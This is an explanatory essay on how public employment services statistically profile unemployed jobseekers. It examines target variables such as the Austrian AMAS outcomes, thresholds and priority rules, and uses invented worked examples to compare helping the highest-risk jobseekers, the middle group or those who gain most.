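# Value Choices in the Statistical Profiling of Unemployed Jobseekers

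## What is statistical profiling of the unemployed, and how does it work?

Statistical profiling is a way for public employment services to decide which unemployed jobseekers should get help, how soon, and how much. These state agencies register jobseekers, advise them and assign them to publicly funded labour market programmes, such as counselling, training or hiring subsidies. Profiling means estimating jobseekers' prospects and sorting them by the result. Statistical profiling does this with a model fitted to the records of earlier jobseekers. The model usually estimates the chance of long-term unemployment, which many countries define as more than twelve months out of work and others as more than six.

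### Why agencies ration help

Employment services differ a good deal in what they offer. In *Public Employment Services urged to boost response to labour market shocks* (2026), WAPES, the world association of these agencies, reports that only 38% of the countries it surveyed offer the full range of services, including both income support and labour market programmes. Many agencies are also short of staff. In *Trends in PES*, Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues (2026) surveyed the 32 agencies of the European network in spring 2025. Twenty-four named limited staff as a challenge, and twenty had fewer staff than two years before. Greece is an extreme case, with an average of 665 clients per counsellor in May 2024, according to the OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers*. A counsellor who spent 1,600 working hours a year only on meeting clients would have less than two and a half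 hours a year for each.

So capacity, the number of people an agency can serve with a given measure, falls well short of the number on its books. Most of those people do not need much, though. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) examines about 554,000 spells of unemployment that began in Germany between 2010 and 2015, and only about 15% of them passed the twelve-month mark. Money that goes to the other 85% is in large part what economists call deadweight, the cost of helping people who would have found work anyway. (The share looks higher in a snapshot of everyone unemployed at one time, because long spells pile up there. *Time to activate labour market policies* (2025), by the OECD's trade union committee TUAC, gives 20.7% as the OECD average for 2024.)

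Agencies want to forecast long-term unemployment in the first weeks after a person registers. If they waited twelve months, they could identify the long-term unemployed without error, but it would be too late to prevent it. An early forecast is possible because the people who stay unemployed longest already differ from the others when they register. In Swedish data, *Duration Dependence and Job Search over the Spell* (2025) finds that 49% of the quarter with the longest spells, which lasted over two years, were born abroad, compared with 25% of the quarter with the shortest.

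### From past records to an intervention

A profiling system starts from an employment agency's records of past clients: their age, schooling, earlier jobs, earlier benefit claims, and how long they stayed registered. Someone has to decide which years of data still resemble the present and how to handle people with incomplete records. According to *Statistical profiling in public employment services* (Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven, 2019), which compares systems across the OECD countries, Austria's employment service has a complete work history for only about two thirds of its new clients. Those with incomplete histories are mostly young people, migrants and people who have spent long periods outside the labour market.

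The agency next chooses the target variable, which is the recorded outcome that the model is trained to predict. Australia chose twelve months of unemployment, and Flanders chose six. US states predict whether a claimant will use up 26 weeks of unemployment benefit, New Zealand has modelled the lifetime cost of income support, and Austria chose spells of unsubsidised work. Each of these is a true record of something that happened to people, so an agency cannot use more data to decide which one it ought to care about.

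The predictors are the facts about a jobseeker that go into the model. Desiere and colleagues sort them into socio-economic traits, job readiness, motivation, and opportunities in the region. The Flemish tool uses more than 400 characteristics, whereas the developers of the Dutch Work Profiler cut 550 candidate items to 20. Data can show which facts improve a forecast, but not whether the state may use them. Swedish law keeps gender out of the model, and US law rules out age, gender and race.

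Then analysts fit the model. The commonest type is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of predictors into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \beta_2 x_{i2} + \dots + \beta_k x_{ik})}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the estimated probability that person $i$ has the outcome, the $x$ values are that person's predictors, and the $\beta$ values are weights. The model is fitted by finding the weights that make the outcomes in the old records most probable. An invented model might have a constant of −2.2, a weight of 0.9 for an earlier long spell of unemployment and a weight of 0.5 for having no vocational qualification. A jobseeker with neither feature then has a probability of about 10%. A jobseeker with both has a sum of −0.8 and a probability of about 31%.

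Other methods do the same job. Flanders uses a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, and Estonia uses gradient boosting, which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. AMAS, the Austrian system better known as the AMS algorithm, is close to a lookup table. It groups people by thirteen characteristics and assigns each new client the success rate of past clients in the same group (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025, *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool*).

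For a new jobseeker, the fitted model produces a risk score, the estimated probability of the bad outcome. (Several agencies instead report the probability of finding work, so a low score means high risk.) The score forecasts what will happen to a person but does not estimate a treatment effect, which is the difference a programme would make to that person. *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers*, an overview from the labour economics institute IZA, lists this among the drawbacks of current models.

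Thresholds then divide the scores into categories. In Flanders, jobseekers with a probability below 35% of finding work within six months go into the red group. The orange group covers probabilities from 35% to just under 50%, yellow from 50% to just under 65%, and green 65% and above. Jobseekers whose data are too incomplete for a score go into a fifth group, black. Nothing in the records makes 35% a better threshold than 30%. The original US scheme had no fixed threshold. States ranked claimants by risk and worked down the list until no places were left, so the budget in effect set the threshold.

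The priority rule turns scores into an order of service. Flemish counsellors see the red and black groups first and the others as capacity allows. *Highest risk first* is the familiar rule, and *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) expresses the aim behind it as

$$u(y,a) = a \cdot \mathbf{1}\{y \ge t\}$$

where $a$ is 1 if the agency serves the person and 0 if it does not, $y$ is the length of the person's unemployment, and the last term equals 1 when $y$ reaches the cut-off $t$. An agency with this aim earns one point for every long-term unemployed person it reaches, whatever the help then does for them. Other rules are possible, and some agencies prefer the middle of the range.

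The last step is the intervention, which is what the agency does with a jobseeker because of the score. The agency may interview them early instead of directing them to a website, send them on a training course, require them to attend an appointment or monitor them more closely. In Australia, the score also affects how much the state pays the private firm that takes on the jobseeker as a client.

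People choose the records, the target, the permitted predictors, the type of model, the threshold, the priority rule and the intervention. Only the calculation of weights and scores runs without a human decision.

### Caseworkers, rules and models

Agencies sorted jobseekers long before they had statistical models, and many still use other methods. One is to rely on the caseworker's judgment. When Desiere and colleagues wrote, German caseworkers interviewed each jobseeker for an hour and then placed them in an "easy" or a "hard-to-integrate" group. An interview can pick up information that no register records, but interviewing everyone takes time, and the result depends on who conducts the interview.

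Fixed rules are cheaper. Until October 2018, the Flemish service aimed to see jobseekers under 25 within four months and everyone else within twelve. A young Flemish jobseeker was more likely to find work than a 55-year-old with the same schooling, yet was also more likely to get a caseworker. The rule followed a political promise to young people, and anyone who read it could see that it favoured them. Rules can also become complicated. Poland used a points system with an online questionnaire, Greece sorts people into five groups using about 30 questions, and Catalonia has a rule-based model, which *From rules to forests* (Junquera and Kern, 2025) compared with statistical ones.

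Officials set the weights in a points system, whereas those in a statistical model are estimated from past outcomes. In practice agencies mix the methods. The Dutch service uses a model to decide whom to interview early, and a rule guarantees everyone else an interview after six months. Under AMAS, jobseekers under 25 are moved from the lowest group to the middle one whatever their score, and caseworkers make the final decision.

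### Two kinds of error

Every method misclassifies some jobseekers. A false positive is a jobseeker whom the agency classes as high-risk but who would have found work before becoming long-term unemployed. A false negative is one whom it classes as low-risk but who becomes long-term unemployed.

Suppose that 100 people register as unemployed in the same week and none of them gets any help, so we can see what happens without it. Fifteen become long-term unemployed, in line with the German figure. All other numbers in this example are invented. The agency is planning for 20 counselling places, and its model marks the 20 people with the highest scores.

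| | Became long-term unemployed | Found work in time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as high-risk | 8 | 12 (false positives) | 20 |
| Classed as low-risk | 7 (false negatives) | 73 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

A lottery for the 20 places would have reached three of the fifteen on average, so the model did much better than chance. But it still gave most of the places to people who did not need them and missed almost half of those who did. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when the outcome is uncommon. The model classified 81 of the 100 people correctly, while classing everyone as low-risk would have got 85 right.

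If the agency doubles its places to 40, it might catch twelve of the fifteen, with 28 false positives. That would reach four more people but add sixteen unnecessary places. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a place costs, what the counselling achieves, and whether attendance is a benefit or a burden to those who did not need it, none of which the table shows.

### From the 1990s to 2026

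The United States was the first country to adopt statistical profiling. In 1993 the Clinton administration required states to identify the claimants most likely to exhaust their unemployment benefits and refer them to compulsory re-employment services. According to Desiere and colleagues, the system became fully operational in 1996. Australia followed in 1998 with the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, a score based on a questionnaire. It handed its employment services to outside contractors the same year.

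Statistical profiling spread in Europe mostly after the financial crisis, when more people registered as unemployed without a matching rise in budgets. The Dutch Work Profiler started in some regions in 2011 and went national in 2015. Ireland introduced its model during a period of high unemployment, and Flanders introduced its own in October 2018. Switzerland tested several tools but dropped them because they lacked accuracy and acceptance among caseworkers. Austria began work on its model, AMAS, in 2015. The 2019 comparison lists it as introduced in November 2018, but Eppel and colleagues, writing in January 2025, describe it as fully developed but still not in use because of the data protection authority's concerns.

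No single register lists the systems running in 2026, and the evidence is fresher for some countries than for others.

| Country | Statistical system | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium (Flanders) | Random forest, colour groups | Jalvingh and colleagues, survey of 2025 |
| Croatia | Statistical support, counsellor decides | Jalvingh and colleagues, survey of 2025 |
| Estonia | Gradient boosting, about 60 variables | Jalvingh and colleagues, survey of 2025 |
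| Italy | Profiling tools that vary by region | Jalvingh and colleagues, survey of 2025 |
| Netherlands | Work Profiler | Jalvingh and colleagues, survey of 2025 |
| Sweden | Prediction of job outcomes | Jalvingh and colleagues, survey of 2025 |
| Ireland | Probability of exit to work within 12 months | OECD, *Digital solutions* |
| Turkey | Three risk levels from 27 parameters | Euroguidance, undated |
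| Australia, Denmark | Job Seeker Classification Instrument; decision tree | OECD, relying on the 2019 comparison |
| New Zealand, United States | Cost models; separate models in each state | Desiere and colleagues, 2019 |

The Turkish entry comes from Euroguidance's *AI supported profile counselling in Turkish employment service*, which describes a tool that predicts unemployment of more than six months. Several other countries are borderline cases. Norway uses computer-assisted sorting that a counsellor must confirm, and the French service uses profiling results in its action plans for jobseekers, but neither description makes clear how much the process relies on a fitted model. Finland expects an AI-based assessment of support needs in 2027. The 2025 survey describes Austrian profiling as "mostly digital", which leaves open whether AMAS has started.

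Headline percentages can mislead, because "profiling" often includes rules and caseworker tools as well as statistical models. In the OECD's 2023 survey, which left out the United States and the United Kingdom, 78% of employment services used some profiling tool, but only about one in six used one with AI. The European Commission's *Trends in PES* (2026), a news item on the Jalvingh survey, reports that 63% of agencies use AI for profiling or matching. The survey report itself gives 60% for AI of any kind, including chatbots, so the 63% figure for a narrower use cannot be right.

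### What the agencies are trying to achieve

Jalvingh and colleagues also asked the 32 European agencies for their main objectives for 2025. Eleven named reducing or avoiding long-term unemployment, eight moving people off the register into work, and four lasting employment. These goals can conflict when only one counselling place is left. It could go to the 58-year-old with the worst score, to the claimant whose benefits cost the most, or to the young parent who would gain most from it.

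Several goals can compete in the design of a profiling system. An agency may want fewer people to stay unemployed for more than twelve months. A finance ministry may want to reduce benefit spending, which is the goal closest to the American and New Zealand targets. A third goal is to help the worst-off, which can apply even when spending the same money on others would bring more people into work. Equal treatment requires that people with similar needs get similar service, and that no group bears more than its share of the errors. Another goal is to help people find good jobs, judged by pay and how long the jobs last, which a count of people leaving the register doesn't measure.

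The sixth is personal choice, meaning how much say jobseekers have over being profiled and over what follows. In the 2019 comparison, Danish jobseekers could choose whether to use the profiling tool and saw their full results if they did. In the United States, both the profiling and the services that followed were compulsory.

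## What does the model predict, and who chose that outcome?

An agency's database has no column for aims such as "less long-term unemployment" or "better jobs", so the model has to predict a target variable that stands in for them. The choice of target determines which past jobseekers count as successes and which as failures, and the model then gives new jobseekers a good or bad score depending on which group they resemble.

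### What counts as success

In the United States, Congress chose benefit exhaustion as the outcome in the 1993 profiling law. In *Review of statistical profiling*, published by the World Bank, Duell and de Moraes count 50 state agencies that predict it. A claimant counts as a success if they stop drawing benefits before the entitlement runs out, whether because they found a job or for any other reason. Starting work in week 25 therefore counts the same as starting in week 2, but starting just after the last payment counts as a failure. Kentucky avoids this cutoff by predicting how long a claimant will draw benefits, and one other agency predicts the share of the entitlement that the claimant will use.

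Exhaustion also depends on how many weeks of benefit a person was entitled to. If two claimants are out of work for the same length of time, the one with the shorter entitlement may exhaust it while the other does not. Seven state agencies use the length of entitlement as a predictor. This improves the forecast, but the outcome still reflects both the person's job search and the benefit rules.

German law sets the threshold for long-term unemployment at twelve months. Under the Social Code, as paraphrased in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021), time on a labour market programme does not interrupt a spell of unemployment, and neither does sickness or another break of up to six weeks. The German employment agency made very little use of statistical profiling when the paper was written. Kern, Bach and colleagues fitted their own models to the agency's records,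 using the legal definition as the outcome to predict.

This target applies to spells of unemployment, not to people. In the data for 2010 to 2016, 15.2% of spells lasted more than a year, but 26.1% of the 303,724 people had at least one spell that long. A model with this target counts each registration as a new spell, so a worker who alternates for six years between short jobs and short spells on the register never counts as long-term unemployed.

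A spell can also end without a job, since some people stop dealing with the agency. The twelve-month target is therefore close in practice to a third one, which is leaving the register within a set time for any reason. In the Irish model, according to Desiere and colleagues, only exits to employment count as successes. The data used to build the Dutch Work Profiler exclude everyone whose benefit ended within the year for a reason other than work, such as running out. That left 3,618 people, of whom 58% had found work and 42% were still on benefit. This divides people clearly into two groups, but the Work Profiler also has to score new jobseekers who will later leave for other reasons, and its data include nobody like them.

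Austria's employment service, the AMS (Arbeitsmarktservice), counts days of work instead of time on the register. Its definition is the most elaborate and best documented of the four.

### How AMAS defines good and bad prospects

The AMS hired a Viennese research firm, Synthesis Forschung, to build AMAS. The firm's technical documentation, by Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, defines two outcomes. Let $D_i(w)$ be the number of days that jobseeker $i$ spends in unsubsidised employment during the $w$ days after the forecast. Then

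$$Y_i^{\text{short}} = \mathbf{1}\{D_i(210) \ge 90\}, \qquad Y_i^{\text{long}} = \mathbf{1}\{D_i(720) \ge 180\}$$

The short-term outcome is a success if the person works a total of at least 90 days in the next seven months. The long-term outcome is a success if they work a total of at least 180 days in the next two years. In both cases, the days can come from several jobs. The long-term outcome requires work on a smaller share of the days in its window, a quarter compared with 43% for the short-term outcome.

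The job has to be unsubsidised and fully insured, which in Austria excludes jobs that pay below an earnings limit. When the digital rights group epicenter.works asked whether the definition put single parents and the chronically ill at a disadvantage, AMS (2019) replied that part-time work counts.

AMAS estimates a probability for each outcome from a jobseeker's age group, schooling, health, occupation, region and career over the past four years, along with citizenship, gender and (for women only) care duties, the inputs that drew the most criticism. Two cut-offs then produce three groups:

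$$\text{group}_i = \begin{cases} \text{high} & \text{if } p_i^{\text{short}} > 0.66 \\ \text{low} & \text{if } p_i^{\text{long}} < 0.25 \\ \text{middle} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Much of the later literature calls the high, middle and low groups A, B and C. The high and low groups are defined by different outcomes over different periods, and the middle group consists of everyone else.

This rule uses 96 models. Each of the two outcomes has separate models for four populations: people with a complete four-year record, young people, people with a migration background, and people with fragmented careers. Each population has twelve versions per outcome, for different points in a spell from the first day to the 48th month. The windows restart at each point, so a jobseeker's group can change during the spell. Among roughly 440,000 cases with complete records, 32% were in the high group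 at the start and 4% in the low group. The low group made up 45% of those still registered after 12 months and 65% of those still registered after 24. Jobseekers with incomplete records have much poorer scores from the start. Among Viennese jobseekers with fragmented careers, 29% started in the low group and 0%, after rounding, in the high group.

### Three jobseekers

Suppose that three people register as unemployed on 1 January, each with a right to 26 weeks of benefit. All three are invented.

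Marta starts a temporary job on 1 March. It ends on 31 May, after 92 days, and she returns to the unemployment register. She finds no more work before the end of the following year. Josef also starts work on 1 March. His job lasts two years, and the state pays his employer part of his wage throughout. Hanna leaves the register on 1 March to look after her father and stops claiming benefit.

| Target variable | Marta (temporary job) | Josef (subsidised job) | Hanna (care) |
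|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausting 26 weeks of benefit | Failure | Success | Success |
| More than twelve months unemployed | Success, then failure | Depends on the record | Success |
| Leaving the register within twelve months | Success | Success | Success |
| AMAS short-term (90 of 210 days) | Success | Failure | Failure |
| AMAS long-term (180 of 720 days) | Failure | Failure | Failure |

Marta used about eight weeks of benefit before her job. If she can draw the remaining weeks after the job ends, they run out in early October, so she fails the American test. Under the twelve-month target she appears twice, as a success for her first spell, which lasted two months, and as a failure for the new spell that began in June. Her 92 days of work just meet the short-term Austrian test. If the job had ended on 28 May, she would have worked 89 days and failed it.

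Josef's result under the twelve-month target depends on how the agency records his post. If it is recorded as an ordinary job, his unemployment spell ended in March. If it is recorded as a labour market programme, it does not interrupt his unemployment under the German definition, and he becomes long-term unemployed even though he goes to work every day. Under the even stricter AMAS target, his outcome is the same as that of someone who has not worked at all, although he has worked for a wage for nearly the whole two years.

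Excluding subsidised work is reasonable, because an agency that counted it could improve its results by subsidising more jobs, and the forecast would then partly measure how freely the agency had handed out subsidies in the past. But a subsidised job may be the best outcome a 60-year-old with a bad back can realistically expect, and AMAS cannot count it as a good outcome.

The subsidy can also lower a jobseeker's later scores. Holl and colleagues print the weights of one of the 96 models, the short-term one for people with complete records at the start of a spell. For a young Austrian man with no more than compulsory schooling who works in services, lives in a region with a good labour market, and has had one short spell of unemployment in the past four years, the weights add up to 0.75. That is a probability of 68%, which puts him in the high group. If he took part in an employment subsidy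 programme during those four years, the model deducts 0.43 and his probability drops to 58%. Subsidised days do not count towards his employment record. If this brings his share of regular work below 75%, the model deducts another 0.74 and his probability falls to about 40%. These deductions do not show that the subsidy did any harm, because the weights reflect how earlier participants fared, and agencies tend to give subsidies to people who already have trouble finding work.

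Hanna's results are the hardest to judge, because the register doesn't show whether she wanted to care for her father or had to because nobody else would. If the model predicts exits from the register, people like Hanna will look like low risks, and an agency that serves the highest risks first will pass over them, including those who would rather have had a job. AMAS would class the same people as having poor prospects. Under the Irish target she would also count as a failure, and the Dutch researchers would have left her out.

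None of the targets takes account of what the jobs pay, whether they match a person's skills, or whether the person wanted them.

### Does the outcome capture the aim?

Psychologists use the word "construct" for something that a test is supposed to measure but nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. A test has *construct validity* if it measures that construct and not something else. "Labour market prospects" and "need for help" are also constructs. A model's accuracy does not show whether its target is valid, because accuracy only measures how well the model predicts the outcome that somebody picked. A model could perfectly predict which jobseekers will exhaust their benefits and still be a poor guide to who needs a counsellor.

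One way to check validity is to see whether the measure covers every part of the concept. Austrian law requires the AMS to bring workers and jobs together in a way that is as complete, economically sensible and lasting as possible, and to match jobs to the jobseeker's wishes as far as possible (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023, the supreme administrative court's ruling on AMAS). The long-term outcome bears some relation to "lasting", though 180 days out of 720 is a low threshold. Neither outcome measures whether a job matches the jobseeker's wishes.

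In the printed short-term model, the same young man with steady work behind him and no earlier unemployment has a 52% probability of getting 90 days' work in the next seven months. If he has registered as unemployed in at least three of the past four years, with each spell under 180 days, the probability is 89%. Holl and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it is likely due to hotel staff and building workers, who lose their jobs every year and usually have another within months. The score makes sense as a forecast, but it is much less convincing as a measure of someone's position on the labour market, since it is far higher for a man who keeps losing his job than for one who has just lost a job for the first time.

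The inference from a jobseeker's prospects to their need for support is weaker still. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling: The AMAS Case*, tested the Austrian model on data about young jobseekers in Vienna. They had to assume that a person who finds work did not need support, which they concede is a simplification. People find work despite needing help, or find bad work because they did not get it. The model's inputs also omit some of what a counsellor would call need. The court noted in its ruling that AMAS takes no account of motivation, addiction, debts or housing.

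### How a vague aim becomes a prediction problem

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), by Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, examines how gaps like these arise, drawing on six months of fieldwork with a company's data science team. One of the team's projects was for a business that connected car dealers with would-be buyers who had poor credit. The business wanted to send the dealers better customers, so the people involved had to define "better" as something a model could predict. They reasoned that a good customer was one a dealer would agree to finance, and that a dealer would probably finance someone with a high enough credit score, so the model could predict credit scores. Each step was sensible but took the project a little further from the original request. Passi and Barocas found that people settled such steps by negotiation, considering the data they had and what a model could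 do with them. They rarely discussed whether one version of the problem was fairer than another.

The Austrian documents suggest a similar path. The AMS asked for a model of jobseekers' chances of "integration" into regional labour markets. Holl and colleagues write that they turned successful integration into two target functions "in coordination" with the AMS. They number these 1 and 3, so there was presumably a second that was dropped. That fits AMS's *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter from the agency's chairman to the Austrian equal treatment ombud, which says the developers tried several indicators of later employment and ended up with two. The letter defends the choice of inputs at length, mostly on grounds of accuracy, but gives no reason for choosing 90 days instead of 60 or 120. When epicenter.works asked about the definition of success, AMS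 replied that the definition came from professional expertise and that the agency could not see how it disadvantaged any group.

In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) examined eight documents about the system and found no public explanation of the time windows. They report that Austria's Ombudsman Board, which handles complaints about public administration, had criticised the same omission. Labour market experts can help answer some of the questions here, such as how long a job has to last before it usually leads to another, but their expertise cannot settle whether three months of any work at all is a good result for the person concerned.

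Accounts differ on how the cut-offs of 66% and 25% were chosen. Allhutter and colleagues read the documentation as saying that the developers maximised the sum of two rates, the share of successes and the share of failures that the model predicts correctly. They contrast this with the chairman's letter. But the documentation describes that method only as an option. Where it introduces the two figures, it says that the developers took the hit rate into account, which agrees with the letter. The chairman wrote that the AMS set the cut-offs so that about 80% of forecasts for the high group and 85% for the low group would be correct. Uncertain cases would then fall into the middle group, which he described as erring on the safe side.

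This reason concerns only accuracy. If a model's probabilities are right on average, the hit rate in the top group is the average probability of the people in it, and the agency can raise it by raising the cut-off. The AMS could have reached 90% with a smaller high group or 75% with a larger one. Which is better depends on what happens to the people just above the cut-off, who were to receive less intensive service than those just below it.

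Other parts of AMAS have an openly political or legal basis. Everyone under 18 goes into the middle group because the law requires them to be in education or training, and the rule that keeps under-25s out of the low group follows from a state guarantee of training. The letter attributes changes in the agency's priorities for women and refugees to instructions from the minister. A voter who disliked the policy on young jobseekers would know which law to object to, but the only justification given for the 90 days is a contractor's report and a reference to expertise.

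The American arrangement is better in this one respect, because Congress chose benefit exhaustion in a public statute, and anyone who thinks it is the wrong goal knows who chose it. That openness does not make it a better target, since Hanna still counts as a success under it.

### The case for simple administrative targets

Agencies have good reason to prefer outcomes of this kind, because the records already exist and cover almost everybody. The German data give the start and end of each spell to the day. The alternative is to ask people how they are doing, and many do not answer. The Dutch researchers sent out about 33,000 questionnaires to collect their predictors and ended up with 3,618 people to analyse. A target based on job satisfaction would face the same problem, and people who did not reply would probably differ from those who did.

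A plain count of days or months also prevents officials from deciding afterwards that a programme succeeded because its participants seem more confident. An outsider with access to the records can recalculate the result, and a later government can compare its figures with its predecessor's.

Comparisons work well within one agency over time, as long as the rules stay the same. They work much less well between countries, partly because some set the threshold at six months and others at twelve. Two agencies that both use twelve months may also treat a training course or a subsidised job differently, so Josef could count as long-term unemployed in one country and employed in the other. Comparing the models' accuracy is riskier still. The AMS reports accuracy of 80% and 85%, but only for the high and low groups, which at the start of a spell contain 36% of the cases with complete records. The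 agency says that it makes no forecast for the middle group and therefore cannot be wrong about it.

People are unlikely to dispute a simple record that Marta worked for 92 days, but the record doesn't show whether that was a success. It may even make people less likely to argue about that, because a precise number gives the impression that somebody has already settled the question. A model is also hard to dispute when people can't see how it works. In August 2019 the AMS had published the weights of only one of its 96 models, and it told epicenter.works that documenting the others would cost around €4,500.

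The argument for using administrative data is a good one, but it supports many possible targets, including some that cover pay and job quality. These are usually left out on the grounds that agencies have to work with what they record, yet German agencies, at least, record quite a lot. Kern and colleagues used the daily wage in a person's last job, the skill level it required, whether it was full-time and whether it was fixed-term as predictors. An agency with the same records could predict whether someone will be in a permanent job a year from now, or in one that pays at least 80% of their former wage. Where it records the reason for leaving, it could also count exits to care separately, so that Hanna would at least not appear as either a success or a failure. Some of these outcomes may be harder to forecast, and staff would have to explain them to jobseekers and ministers. An agency might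 reasonably decide to leave out pay for these reasons, but it could no longer attribute the omission to the data.

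## Who should be helped first: those at greatest risk, those who gain most, or those in the middle?

An agency that has scored its clients still needs a rule for whom to help first, because it has more clients than places. The Flemish rule gives priority to the people with the worst prospects. Austria's employment service planned to concentrate on people in the middle. Many economists would instead give each place to the person who would gain most from it, but a risk score doesn't measure that gain.

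### Risk and treatment effect

Let $Y = 1$ mean that a jobseeker becomes long-term unemployed, and let $x$ stand for what the agency knows about them. $Y(0)$ is the outcome if they get no help, and $Y(1)$ is the outcome if they do. Risk and treatment effect are then

$$r(x) = P(Y(0)=1 \mid x), \qquad \tau(x) = P(Y(0)=1 \mid x) - P(Y(1)=1 \mid x)$$

The risk $r(x)$ is the probability of long-term unemployment without help, and the treatment effect $\tau(x)$ is the fall in that probability with help. No record contains both outcomes for one person, because each jobseeker either got the help or did not. Researchers therefore have to estimate the effect by comparing people who got help with similar people who did not. The comparison is most reliable when a lottery decided who got help.

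Analysts who fit a profiling model make no such comparison. They estimate how often people with characteristics $x$ became long-term unemployed in the past, when some of them did get help. If a share $e(x)$ of the group got it, and chance decided who, then the rate of long-term unemployment in the records is

$$r(x) - e(x)\,\tau(x)$$

Suppose a group's risk without help is 60%, and half its members got counselling that lowered their risk by 20 points. The recorded rate is 50%, the same as in a group whose risk was 50% and who got no help, or help that had no effect. More records would let an agency measure the 50% more precisely, but not tell these groups apart. A profiling model therefore does not, strictly speaking, even estimate the risk without help, although its estimate is close to that risk where few people got help or the help had little effect.

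A person's risk limits how much help can reduce it. Help can take at most 10 percentage points off a risk of 10%, but could take far more off a risk of 90%. An agency has to find out whether a particular programme achieves that larger reduction.

### Four jobseekers and two places

Suppose four people register in the same week and the agency has two places to give. It offers either counselling or an intensive programme, such as months of training with a personal coach. The figures are invented.

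| | Risk without help | Fall with counselling | Fall with intensive programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 10% | 5 points | 2 points |
| Karl | 40% | 20 points | 8 points |
| Lena | 60% | 15 points | 15 points |
| Otto | 90% | 3 points | 25 points |

If nobody gets help, the four risks add up to 200 points, so the agency can expect two of the four jobseekers to become long-term unemployed. How much it can lower that total depends on who gets the two places.

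| Who gets the places | Total fall, counselling | Total fall, intensive programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lena and Otto (highest risks) | 18 points | 40 points |
| Karl and Lena (the middle) | 35 points | 23 points |
| Two people drawn by lot, on average | 21.5 points | 25 points |

The best pair to help is Karl and Lena if the places are for counselling, but Lena and Otto if they are for the intensive programme, even though the four people and their risk scores are the same in both cases. Serving the highest risks first does worse than a lottery when the places are for counselling, and serving the middle first does worse than a lottery when they are for the intensive programme.

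Lena gets a place either way, so the choice is between Karl and Otto. Counselling would lower Otto's risk by 3 points and Karl's by 20. Choosing Otto is therefore right only if a point off his risk counts more than about 6.7 times as much as a point off Karl's (20 ÷ 3). Someone might believe that it does, because Otto is in a far worse position, but a minister who announces that the neediest will come first has probably not considered a figure like this.

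An agency with one place on each programme would do better still by counselling Karl and putting Otto on the intensive programme, for a total of 45 points. Ranking people in a single order of priority leaves out this option, because it determines only who gets help first, not which kind of help each person gets.

### Why start with the highest risks?

The moral argument for helping those at greatest risk first is that people who face years without work are worse off than people who face a few months, and a public service owes most to those who are worst off. The efficiency argument is that *deadweight* is lowest at the top of the risk ranking, where few people would have found work anyway. The first benefit of profiling given in *Profiling tools for early identification of jobseekers who need extra support* is that agencies can direct their costly, intensive services at the jobseekers most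 at risk.

The rule is also practical. An agency needs only the risk model it already has, staff can explain the order to a jobseeker in a sentence, and an auditor can check whether they followed it. Services for high-risk jobseekers can also work. In a Kentucky experiment, Black, Smith and colleagues found that compulsory services for claimants with high scores shortened their time on benefit by about 2.2 weeks on average.

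The usual targets can also hide how much help benefits people with the longest spells of unemployment. If counselling shortens Otto's unemployment from three years to eighteen months, a twelve-month target records no effect, because he is long-term unemployed either way. Cutting Karl's spell from thirteen months to eleven counts as a full success. Ranking people by the effect of help on a twelve-month target therefore tends to undervalue help for those with the longest spells. Many studies avoid this problem by measuring days of unemployment instead.

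*Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) compares jobseekers in Flanders whom the algorithm sent to counselling with those who asked for it and those whom counsellors picked. The people sent by the algorithm made up only a small fraction of the sample, which raises doubt about how closely Flanders follows its own rule.

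### The middle group

Under the Austrian plan, as Allhutter and colleagues describe it, the AMS would spend most on the middle group of jobseekers. People with good prospects would need little, and those with poor prospects would get a cheaper form of support. This amounts to triage, because the agency assumes that people with good prospects will manage without help and that its usual programmes will not do much for those with poor prospects.

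There is a mathematical reason to expect the largest effects in the middle. In a logistic model, a predictor raises or lowers the weighted sum, and the same change in the sum moves the probability furthest when that probability is close to 50%. For a small change $\delta$, the probability moves by about

$$r(1-r)\,\delta$$

Suppose that help worked like another predictor in the model, taking 0.5 off everyone's sum. Risks of 10, 40, 60 and 90% would then fall by 3.7, 11.2, 12.4 and 5.5 points. People with very low or very high risks are so far from the borderline that a modest amount of help would rarely change their outcome. If help did work this way, an agency could find the people who gain most by looking for scores near 50%, without running any experiments.

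But that condition may not hold. A programme need not shift everyone's sum by the same amount, and the intensive programme in the invented example does not. The AMS also chose its cut-offs to reach a certain accuracy, not to find the largest effects. At the start of a spell, the resulting middle group contains about 64% of jobseekers with complete records, so serving the middle first excludes hardly anyone with poor prospects at that stage and leaves caseworkers to choose among most of their clients. The low group grows as spells lengthen, so the rule then excludes more people with poor prospects.

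The idea also has supporters in Flanders. In June 2026, a council advised VDAB, the Flemish employment service, to concentrate again on matching jobseekers to vacancies, according to Drimble's news item *VDAB moet ambitie loslaten om iedereen aan het werk te helpen* ("VDAB must give up its ambition to help everyone into work", 2026). The council would exclude people who can find a job unaided and people who have other problems to deal with first, which leaves those in the middle.

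### Serving those who gain most

The economists argue that an agency provides counselling to change what happens to people, so it should give each place to the person whose outcome would change most. If the aim is to have as few long-term unemployed people as possible, and every place costs the same, no other way of filling the places gives a lower expected number. Under this rule, the choice of people also depends on the programme, whereas the other two rules select the same people for a brochure as for a year's training.

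The best evidence for it comes from Flanders. *At-Risk or Responsive?* (Spinnewijn, Ernst and colleagues, September 2026) uses VDAB's records to study job search counselling. It makes three comparisons, each using a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares jobseekers just above and just below a cut-off where the help people get changes abruptly. These jobseekers are nearly alike, so if their later employment differs, the help is the likely cause. The results are credible for people close to the cut-off and less so for people far from it, which is one reason to use three cut-offs instead of one.

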